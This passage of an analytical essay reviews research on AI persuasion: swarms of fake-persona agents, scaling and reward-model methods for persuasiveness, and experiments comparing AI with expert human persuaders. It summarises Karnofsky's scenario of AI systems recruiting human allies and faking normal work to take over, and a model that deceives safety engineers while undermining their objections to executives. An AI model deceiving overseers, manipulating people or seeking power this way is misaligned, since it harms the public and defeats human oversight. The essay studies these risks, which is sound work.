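The incident record also seems to support this view, since most of the serious incidents that developers have disclosed involve agents breaking into computer systems. But deaths have followed conversations with chatbots, and those conversations required no autonomous capability. The comparison is also uneven because break-ins are easier to detect than persuasion.

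## The view that serious harm needs both abilities

On a third view, many of the worst harms need both persuasion and autonomous capability, so which arrives first matters less than when someone can combine them. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities, with persuasion and long-horizon planning as separate entries, and expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several. They did not say which combinations would be worst. Kokotajlo co-wrote the paper, although three years earlier he had described how persuasion tools might do great harm without any agency.

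### What an agent adds to persuasion

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) lists four things a propagandist needs to use a language model: a model that writes realistic text, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience whose beliefs the text can change. A more persuasive model helps with the writing and with changing beliefs, but it does not open social media accounts or decide which communities to approach. Goldstein and colleagues mostly pictured human propagandists doing that work.

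Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026, describe agents doing it instead. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories,
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content,
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond,
- need little human oversight, and
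- can work across several platforms.

Most of this describes autonomous capability, and none of it requires unusual skill at argument. One operator could use AI agents to run thousands of fake personas. The agents could test many versions of a message, spread the ones that work, and stay in a community long enough for its members to accept them. For example, an account in a parents' group might answer questions about school places for two months before suggesting that the election office seems unreliable.

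A swarm could also persuade by faking agreement among peers, which a single chatbot cannot do. Schroeder and colleagues argue that what their peers seem to think changes people's opinions more than evidence does. Forty accounts that appear unconnected could therefore make a fringe opinion look like common sense, even if each account argues badly.

Schroeder and colleagues' main historical example is the Russian Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation in 2016. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think the case illustrates the limits of human staff, who cost money, work slowly and can test few variations. The case is stronger evidence that a campaign needs reach than that AI agents would provide that reach, since many more posts might still reach mostly the same 1%. They present the harms as conditional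 and say that much depends on how platforms rank and moderate content.

### What persuasion adds to an agent

Agents also need things that people control, such as money, buildings and passwords. Holden Karnofsky makes this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), which imagines a large population of AI systems, each about as capable as a skilled person, trying to overthrow humanity. People could switch off the servers the systems run on, so the systems could recruit human allies through deception, threats or promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, making it hard for the authorities to see what is going on.

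Karnofsky's other routes depend less on persuasion. The systems might exploit security holes in a company's servers and use the machines for their own ends while faking normal work. An agent with money could also hire people who never ask what the job is for, which takes no more persuasive skill than writing a job advertisement. Some harms need no persuasion at all. For example, an agent could break into a hospital's network and wipe its records, though it would have to persuade someone if it wanted a ransom. The argument that agents need persuasion is therefore weaker than the argument that persuaders need reach, and where agents do need persuasion, an ordinary level may be enough.

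### The earlier date and the later date

Suppose AI becomes persuasive enough to cause a particular harm on date P and autonomous enough on date A. The harm becomes possible on the later date, max(P, A), if it needs both abilities, and on the earlier date, min(P, A), if either alone is enough.

Suppose that P is 2027 and A is 2030. These dates are invented, and the table shows what happens when they change.

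| Change | Harm possible if either ability suffices | Harm possible if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2027 | 2030 |
| Persuasion arrives two years later, in 2029 | 2029 | 2030 |
| Autonomy arrives two years later, in 2032 | 2027 | 2032 |
| The dates swap, so that autonomy arrives in 2027 and persuasion in 2030 | 2027 | 2030 |

Suppose persuasive AI arrives in 2027 and capable autonomous agents arrive in 2030. If either ability is enough to cause serious harm, the danger begins in 2027, so precautions should focus on persuasion, and slowing down agents gains no time. If the harm needs both, the danger begins in 2030, and the arrival of persuasive AI gives three years' warning. In that case, delaying persuasion by two years gains no time, but delaying agents by two years postpones the danger by two years. Swapping the arrival dates doesn't change when the danger begins in either case,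 but it reverses the advice about which ability to slow down. Knowing which ability comes first is therefore of little practical use until someone specifies the harm and what it requires.

Whether serious harm needs both abilities or only one also affects how likely it is to become possible by a given date. Suppose each ability has a 50% chance of reaching the required level by 2030. If the two are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one gets there and a 25% chance that both do. But both probably depend on the same general progress in AI, which brings the two figures closer together. If the abilities always arrived at the same time, both figures would be 50%.

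A user may also supply an ability that the model lacks, or outsource it to other people or AI systems, as Shevlane and colleagues point out. A campaign may then need both abilities even though the model needs only one. Given the dates above, a government that employs several hundred propagandists could cause the harm in 2027, because it already has people to plan and run a campaign. A lone extremist would have to wait until 2030 for agents to do that work.

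This view fits part of the argument by Nyhan, Pan and colleagues in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026). They expect some of AI's greatest political effects to come from helping groups with few resources produce and monitor more. They also expect lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion to remain difficult, which is a reason to doubt that mass influence will become easy even once AI has both abilities.

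The two rules treat the required levels as fixed, but strength in one ability can partly make up for weakness in the other. A combination could become dangerous before either ability is dangerous alone. For example, persuasion alone might be enough to cause serious harm in 2033 and autonomy alone in 2035, while a fairly persuasive model run by fairly capable agents could do the same damage in 2029. A developer that compares each ability only with its own threshold would miss the danger from the combination.

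### Reach, effect and durability

For mass influence, a simple product shows how one factor can make up for another:

lasting change = people reached × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

A campaign that reaches a million people, raises support for a policy among them by 8 percentage points and keeps a quarter of that gain ends up with 1,000,000 × 0.08 × 0.25 = 20,000 extra supporters. Doubling the number of people reached, the rise in support or the share of the gain that lasts doubles the total.

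The formula gives reach and persuasive skill equal weight. Ben Tappin, a co-author of both of Hackenburg's studies, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that exposure matters more because it varies more in practice. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Even in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was less than three times as persuasive as randomly recruited members of the public. If a campaign gains 8 points per person, it would have to gain 800 to match an equally persuasive rival with a hundred times its audience, but the maximum possible gain is 100.

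Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to real audiences in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first ran a survey experiment on support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. A chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 points immediately, and about 5 points of that gain remained five weeks later. They then estimated how many votes each method could win outside the survey, counting each extra supporter as a vote.

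| Method | People reached | Lasting effect | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, with paid survey participants | 110,000 | 5 points | 5,500 |
| Chatbot, with people recruited through adverts on Meta's platforms | 1.1 million | 5 points | 57,000 |
| Video, as a YouTube advert that viewers cannot skip | 42 million | 0.05 points | 21,000 |

The video's effect is so small because Chen and colleagues assumed that an advert seen outside a survey has only a hundredth of the effect it has on survey participants told to pay attention. The video still wins almost four times as many votes as the chatbot does among survey participants, because it reaches nearly 400 times as many people.

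The Meta estimate is larger, but it assumes that half of American adults see the advert and respond as people did in a small trial. In that trial, which offered people a dollar to talk to the chatbot, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advert sent at least two messages. An agent could place such adverts and answer everyone who replied, but it would still have to interest the other 99%.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with the video. I would not read much into the chatbot's lower price, because it depends on the figure of one hundredth, the lowest that any of 12 experts gave them.

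The median expert estimate was 14%, which would bring the video's cost down to about $7 a vote. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the chatbot would work as well on the public as it had on survey participants.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. A campaign that talks to each person once would therefore lose most of its gains, but agents could keep returning to the same people. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

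The view that serious harm needs both abilities is weakest when the persuader already has an audience. If a company's assistant had 300 million users and lastingly raised their support for a policy by 0.1 percentage points, the policy would gain 300,000 supporters, and the company would not need an autonomous agent or an exceptional persuader to do it.

### When one person is enough

The product gives everyone equal weight, but some people have far more power than others. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) cites Sotala's 2018 argument that manipulating a few people could be catastrophic if they hold positions of power. Examples include an official who can order a military strike and an employee who can copy an AI company's most advanced model. Reach hardly matters in such cases, so persuasion alone might seem enough.

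An outsider, though, usually has to approach many people, because no single target is sure to give way. Suppose 500 employees have the necessary access and each approach has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent and nobody raises the alarm, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But if each approach also has a 2% chance of prompting a report that ends the attempt, the chance of succeeding before that happens falls to one in three. Finding the employees, keeping the stories consistent and avoiding suspicion takes an agent or a human team.

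Persuading a single leader may also take planning. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) classifies behaviours that evaluators should test for. In one of them, a model tailors its arguments to decision-makers and gives different people different information. For example, it might discredit safety objections when talking to executives while appearing cooperative to safety engineers. This often takes many interactions, so the model would have to remember what it had told each person and keep pursuing the same goal.

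This reply is weaker when the leader already uses the model every day. One misleading answer before an important decision might then be enough, even if the model had no long-term plan, and the earlier-date rule would apply. It is also unsettled how much persuasion alone could achieve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether a national AI project could gain a decisive advantage over other countries through propaganda and manipulation instead of physical or cyber attacks.

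## How persuasiveness changes with model size, training and prompting

How soon AI persuasion becomes dangerous depends on how quickly models are getting better at it and on what improves them. If size matters most, only the few companies that can afford the largest models will have the most persuasive ones, and progress will depend on how much they spend on computing power. If training methods or prompts matter more, progress could come suddenly, and from people with much less money. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the effects of size, training and prompting in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the largest experiment on the question.

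The three studies took place in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. They had 76,977 participants in total, but many people joined more than one study, so the number of different people was 42,357. Each person in the treatment groups discussed one of 707 political statements with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, though participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. Software randomly chose the model, its instructions and whether it was given information about the participant. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

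### Size

Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in a model's initial training. Compute grows with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the amount of training text. They gave most of the open models the same post-training, on 100,000 general conversations, so that these models differed mainly in size. Some results from their first study are below, with compute relative to the smallest model.

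| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 1 | 1.2 points |
| Qwen 4B | 4 billion | 8 | 3.1 points |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 23 | 5.4 points |
| Llama 8B | 8 billion | 100 | 5.2 points |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 107 | 7.4 points |
| Llama 70B | 70 billion | 875 | 8.0 points |
| Llama 405B | 405 billion | 5,060 | 8.7 points |

Among the uniformly trained models, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Across all the models, including commercial ones such as GPT-4o, it added 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13).

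A straight line may overstate how persuasive the largest models are. Llama 405B took 47 times as much compute as Qwen 32B but was only 1.3 points more persuasive, or about 0.8 points per tenfold increase in compute. A curve fitted these models slightly better than a line did, but not by enough for the researchers to prefer it. Compute is also an imperfect predictor of persuasiveness. Llama 8B and Qwen 32B took almost the same amount, because the smaller model was trained on nearly four times as much text, yet the larger one was 2 points more persuasive.

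For the models that companies had post-trained themselves, the slope of persuasiveness against size was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This interval is too wide to show that size has stopped mattering, but other differences between these models clearly mattered more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, with an estimated five times the compute, moved them by 10.5, and Grok-3, with an estimated twelve times, by only about 9.

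An earlier study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), concluded that returns to model size were diminishing sharply and that persuasiveness was near a ceiling. The researchers recruited 25,982 Americans and gave some of them a persuasive message of about 200 words. Twenty-four models wrote 720 of the messages, on ten political issues, and human researchers wrote the others. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then the leading models, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

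The researchers also scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. Larger models seemed to be more persuasive mainly because small ones often failed at these basics, and the leading models already had perfect scores. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less confidence than the main result.

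The results of the two experiments are similar when both are measured against compute. In the experiment with written messages, persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or 2.9 points (1.26 × 2.30) for ten times the parameters. If developers also train the larger model on ten times as much text, compute rises a hundredfold, so the gain per tenfold increase in compute is about 1.45 points, close to the 1.59 for conversations. Returns diminish in both cases, since each further gain of the same size requires ten times as much compute as the last.

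GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Model size also seems to matter more in conversation. Once a model can write a coherent 200-word argument, a bigger one has little left to improve, but in a chat it must also answer objections and keep finding new things to say. In the table, Llama 405B was over 3 points more persuasive than Qwen 7B, which fits this explanation. However, neither experiment tested it directly, and the two used different countries and issues.

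### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models specifically for persuasion. The simpler was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, here about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study. It added 0.26 points, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

The other method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations for which they knew the person's final opinion, so that it could predict that opinion from the conversation so far. If someone objects that a road charge would hurt poor drivers, for example, the persuading model drafts twelve replies, and the reward model predicts where each would leave the person on the 0-to-100 scale. It might predict 52 after a reply that repeats a point about traffic,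 and 57 after one with figures on who drives into the centre. The person sees only the reply with the highest prediction, and the process repeats when they answer.

How much this helps depends on how different the drafts are. If predictions and true effects both follow bell curves, the expected gain from choosing one reply is

gain = m × r × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, r is the correlation between predicted and true effects, and m depends on the number of drafts, at about 1.63 for twelve and 1.87 for twenty. With s at 1 point and r at 0.5, choosing from twelve drafts gains 0.8 points. Choosing from twenty would gain only 0.9, so better predictions or more varied drafts would help more than adding drafts.

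The reward model added 2.3 points to the open models' average of 7.3, but only 0.6 to the commercial models' average of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. They also consider their result a lower bound, because all the drafts for a given conversation followed the same persuasion strategy.

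They put the largest gain from post-training at 51%, which would raise Llama 8B from the 5.9 points it scored in the second study to 8.9. That is consistent with their finding that Llama 8B with the reward model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that very small, widely available models can be made as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

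That claim needs a qualification, because the small model wrote the replies but a fine-tuned GPT-4o picked them. Fine-tuning the small models themselves had almost no effect. A propagandist with a laptop would also need a good reward model and the thousands of human conversations used to train it. A small open model might be able to pick the replies as well, but this experiment doesn't show that.

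Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got a different result for fine-tuning. They first trained Llama 8B on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to help with persuasion. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments, and finally used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments. After each stage the model wrote short texts on ten political issues, and 835 Americans read texts from one of the versions, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments shifted attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations more than the conspiracy stage did, and preference optimisation added no significant further change.

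This is weak evidence that fine-tuning makes a capable model more persuasive. The comparison was with a model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites, so some of the gain may come from learning to write a proper argument. Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already write one. GPT-4 also did no better than the neutral text, even though GPT-4-Turbo's messages were among the most persuasive in the 2024 experiment. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their study. Their follow-up analysis puts the preference-optimised model well behind the fine-tuned one for people with typical starting attitudes, which is odd because the two models' plain averages are almost equal.

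The largest training gain came from OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed or whether it was trying to make the model more persuasive. Routine updates may therefore increase persuasiveness without anyone intending it, and a developer that tests only its new, larger models would miss the increase.

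### Prompts and personal information

The persuading models received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told them only to be as persuasive as they could, and the others described strategies such as storytelling, appealing to the listener's moral values, or drawing out the listener's views before arguing. The simplest strategy, giving lots of facts and evidence, worked best. Its average effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the listener's views first both did worse than the basic prompt.

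Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. Across the prompts they compared, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than ten without it.

The advantage of this prompt has not carried over to every newer model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports tests of the same information prompt on models from late 2025, measuring the change in the share of people who support a policy. The prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 to 20 percentage points but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. GPT-5 did best when the researchers simply asked it to persuade, and it then often urged people to act, for instance by signing a petition.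 Across all the conversations in these tests, heavy use of sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes of opinion. The researchers did not assign those styles at random, so this can't settle whether facts persuade. They did randomise the prompts, and the GPT-5 result shows that a prompt chosen for one generation of models can make a newer model look much less persuasive than it is.

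Personal information made little difference to persuasion in the levers study. Hackenburg and colleagues tried adding people's initial opinions and reasons to the prompt, fine-tuning on personal data, and giving such data to the reward model. The last two methods also used details such as age, education and party. Personalization increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and no method increased it by more than 1 point. The participants were strangers in a single short chat, not long-term users of an assistant.

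### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, after checking that its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. It judged 81% of the claims accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, it judged 62% of claims accurate with the information prompt and 78% with other prompts. That version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the August 2024 version's. Using the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

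The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from their false claims. When the researchers told Llama 405B to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Fine-tuning raised the open models' accuracy by 4.9 points without significantly changing their persuasiveness. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making many claims, and a model without it might be just as persuasive.

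To estimate how persuasive AI could be if someone used every method at once, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations, and the effect was 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in the 500 conversations were inaccurate.

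### How many points a year?

Suppose the compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, size alone then adds

1.59 × log₁₀ 5 = 1.59 × 0.70 ≈ 1.1 points a year

The 95% interval for the slope implies an annual gain of 0.7 to 1.5 points. The gain stays constant only while compute keeps multiplying at the same rate, which Hackenburg and colleagues doubt can continue indefinitely. They take 10.6 points as the level of leading models in 2025, and doubling that would take more than nine years at the central estimate.

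This is a poor forecast of the whole trend because it assumes that only model size changes. The table expresses the other gains as equivalent years of growth in model size.

| Change | Gain | Equivalent growth in size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o | 3.5 points | 3.2 years |
| Reward model, open models | 2.3 points | 2.1 years |
| Information prompt instead of the basic one | 2.3 points | 2.1 years |
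| Reward model, commercial models | 0.6 points | 7 months |
| Personal information | 0.4 points | 5 months |

OpenAI's two versions of GPT-4o were less than eight months apart, yet the update increased persuasiveness by as much as three years of growth. However, these gains do not amount to a faster annual rate. An operator can add a good prompt only once, and the reward model helped least where a company's own training had already increased persuasiveness the most. The trend's steepness depends on how often someone finds another improvement like the GPT-4o update, which a scaling curve does not show.

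No one appears to have published a series of results from giving every new frontier model the same persuasion test, which would measure the trend directly. The levers study contains a short series for OpenAI models. In its second study, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 GPT-4o both moved people by about 8.5 points, despite an estimated fifteenfold difference in compute. GPT-4.5, which came out more than two years after GPT-3.5, moved them by 11.4. That is a gain of a little under 1.5 points a year, not far from the calculation above, but all of it came between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

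For newer models, the closest evidence comes from two experiments in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which tested models from four companies in August and November 2025. These are the results on raising the minimum wage, again as changes in the share of people who support it.

| Company | August model | Effect | November model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
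| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 14.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 13.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 10.7 |

The August and November results in each row aren't directly comparable because the test changed. In August the chatbots argued against the rise with everyone, while in November they argued against whatever each person already believed. Grok 4 was tested both times and scored 2 points lower in November, which suggests that the second test was harder. Relative to Grok 4, the other three companies' newer models all improved, by 1.5 points for Google, 2.8 for Anthropic and 4.8 for OpenAI. Each of those figures could be off by about 5 points, and any error in Grok's results affects all three, so the improvement may not be real.

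## How AI compares with human persuaders

An effect of 10 or 15 points is hard to judge without knowing what a person could achieve in the same conversation. The earliest experiments compared models with ordinary survey participants. Later ones compared them with people who earned money by persuading, and then with champion debaters and professional fundraisers. AI was still more persuasive, and the most recent experiments also provide some evidence about why.

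### Ordinary people as the baseline

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans hold ten-minute text debates with GPT-4 or with each other. Software assigned each participant to argue for or against a proposition, such as that students should wear uniforms, and the opponent took the other side. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Some opponents, both human and AI, also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

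When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's view were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them (95% interval 26% to 161%). Odds of 1.81 to 1 equal a 64% chance, so GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without the facts, its advantage in odds was 22%, which could easily have been chance. Human opponents did no better with the facts than without them.

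The paper originally concluded that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error and withdrew that claim. The difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The levers study, which had far more participants, found that personal information added less than half a point on average.

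The human opponents were a weak baseline because they had only three or four minutes for each stage of the debate and received no extra pay for changing anyone's mind. GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage and it wrote less than the humans did.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in a quiz. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Both Claude and the human persuaders argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer human persuaders argued for 59.9% of the time.

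Those percentages include answers people would have given anyway, so accuracy is a better measure of the persuaders' effect. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right.

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| Paid human | 78% | 62% |

When arguing for wrong answers, Claude lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15 points, about twice the 8-point drop caused by human persuaders. Quiz takers also followed Claude's advice more often, but this lead started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, which would leave roughly 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer when Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its later advice,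 while human persuaders did not lose trust in this way.

A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders, though it was better at misleading people. Liu and colleagues tested it in a separate study without new human persuaders, so the comparison with humans is less reliable.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the debate and quiz experiments above. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is a lead of 0.4 points, or 1.8 points at the top of the interval.

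This average is a poor guide to current models. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven tested a single written message, not a conversation. The results also varied much more than chance would explain. The average is near zero, but AI won some comparisons and lost others. Hölbling and colleagues looked for the causes of this variation and found that AI did better relative to humans in conversation than in single messages. That fits the other evidence, but their analysis estimated six quantities from 12 results, so I would put little weight on it.

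### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, published June 2026, revised November 2026) addressed the objection that nobody had tested AI against people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations, in which 6,923 people talked to an AI system or to one of 295 human persuaders. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions.

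| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of the public from an online survey platform | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | World-championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each | 4.6 points |
| Coached elite debaters | Debaters who had also used a coaching tool | 4.1 points |
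| Professional canvassers | Staff of a fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 5.9 points |

The human persuaders had a financial incentive to try hard. Experts could win bonuses of £1,000, and canvassers earned £140 an hour. The canvassers also received the issues a week in advance. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all used the information prompt that had worked best in the levers study. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

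The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have said at key moments. It is unclear how much this helped. The debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points in their first experiment and by 4.1 in the next, after coaching. The 4.6-point deficit comes from pooling all three opinion experiments. Coaching may therefore have gained them between half a point and two points, depending on which earlier figure is the baseline, and some of that could be due to practice.

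Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that skilled persuaders in the same group differed little, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. A debater two standard deviations above the average would then be about 1.4 points better than a typical one, which is still well short of AI. This counts against the idea that a few exceptional people would be more persuasive than AI, at least in text. The estimate is indirect because each debater held only about 18 conversations, too few to measure one person's skill precisely.

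Human persuaders do not seem to have lost because they tried to compete on facts. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

### What happened when AI had to slow down

The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to reply. The models wrote 294 words and replied in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a version of the AI that had to write and respond at about the debaters' pace.

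They could set the delay directly, but models often ignore instructions about length. The researchers corrected for this by changing the requested length every day:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. If E is 51 words, M is 60 words and p is 0.4, the model's next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which brings its overall average back towards 51. The constrained AI ended up averaging 55 words per message, with a delay of 92 seconds.

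When AI had to work at the coached debaters' pace, it was about as persuasive as they were. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI, and the debaters trailed the unconstrained AI by almost exactly the same amount.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the reason is the number of fact-checkable claims, which the constraint cut from about 37 per conversation to 12. People's ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned also each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by only about half as much.

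Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Adjusting for the number of claims reduced the gap between humans and AI to 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had lied.

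Because the relationship is logarithmic, each additional claim adds less than the one before. Cutting the number of claims from 37 to 12 halves it about 1.6 times, so if that cut explains the whole 4.2-point loss, each halving removes about 2.6 points. Doubling the number to 74 would then add about 2.6 points, if people could take in that many claims.

This is good evidence that AI's advantage depends on quickly producing a lot of text, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people. The experiment changed length and delay together, and a shorter message loses explanations and replies to objections as well as facts. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than word count did, but more claims might help because one of them is more likely to suit the listener, or because a long list makes a case look strong.

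The earlier experiments mostly fit this explanation. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14, which is close to the fivefold difference between AI and the debaters. GPT-4 had to be brief in the 2025 debates, and without personal data it was not clearly better than its human opponents.

Liu and colleagues suggested a different cause, Claude's greater use of words that express total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". The larger experiments did not support this explanation, because AI used fewer such words than people did and was still more persuasive.

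### Whether speed is a fair advantage

Speed should count in judging what harm a deployed system could do. Anyone who uses a chatbot to persuade people gets its speed automatically and has no reason to slow it down. Similarly, people consider a calculator better than a person at arithmetic, even though the two would tie if the calculator had to work at human pace.

The constraint matters more for claims about superhuman persuasion. Per message, the AI was about as effective as a well-trained debater, and it won by fitting more into each conversation. The experiment gives no sign that it understood people better than any human does or found words no human would think of, which is what "superhuman" suggests. The result roughly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that machines pull ahead where human slowness matters, but they did not expect slowness to matter in persuasion, at least when someone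 is asked to act against their own interests.

The rules also made the human persuaders slower than they might be in practice. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign could give its canvassers prepared answers to common objections. Pasting in 250 words of good evidence in five seconds might close much of the gap, but nobody has tested this. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was also about teams of people using simple software, a stronger baseline than one debater typing alone.

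If the advantage comes from speed, it probably cannot keep growing in the same way. A typical conversation had six turns, so at 294 words a message the AI wrote about 1,760 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take more than seven minutes, half the length of the median conversation. The AI's delay before replying is already under a second. Future models may choose better arguments or learn to use personal information well, but they cannot gain much by writing more, because people's reading speed is now the limit.

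### Text, strangers and volunteers

The same reasoning suggests that AI's lead might be smaller in speech. People talk much faster than they type, and listeners couldn't follow an AI that spoke several times faster than a person. Voice and physical presence might also help human persuaders, particularly canvassers, who do much of their work face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research that found little benefit from using video instead of text in political messages, so this advantage may be modest. Neither point was tested directly, because all the conversations were in writing.

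The persuaders and their listeners were also strangers. AI's lead over strangers does not show that it could out-persuade a friend or family doctor, who can rely on years of trust. The experiments did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians either.

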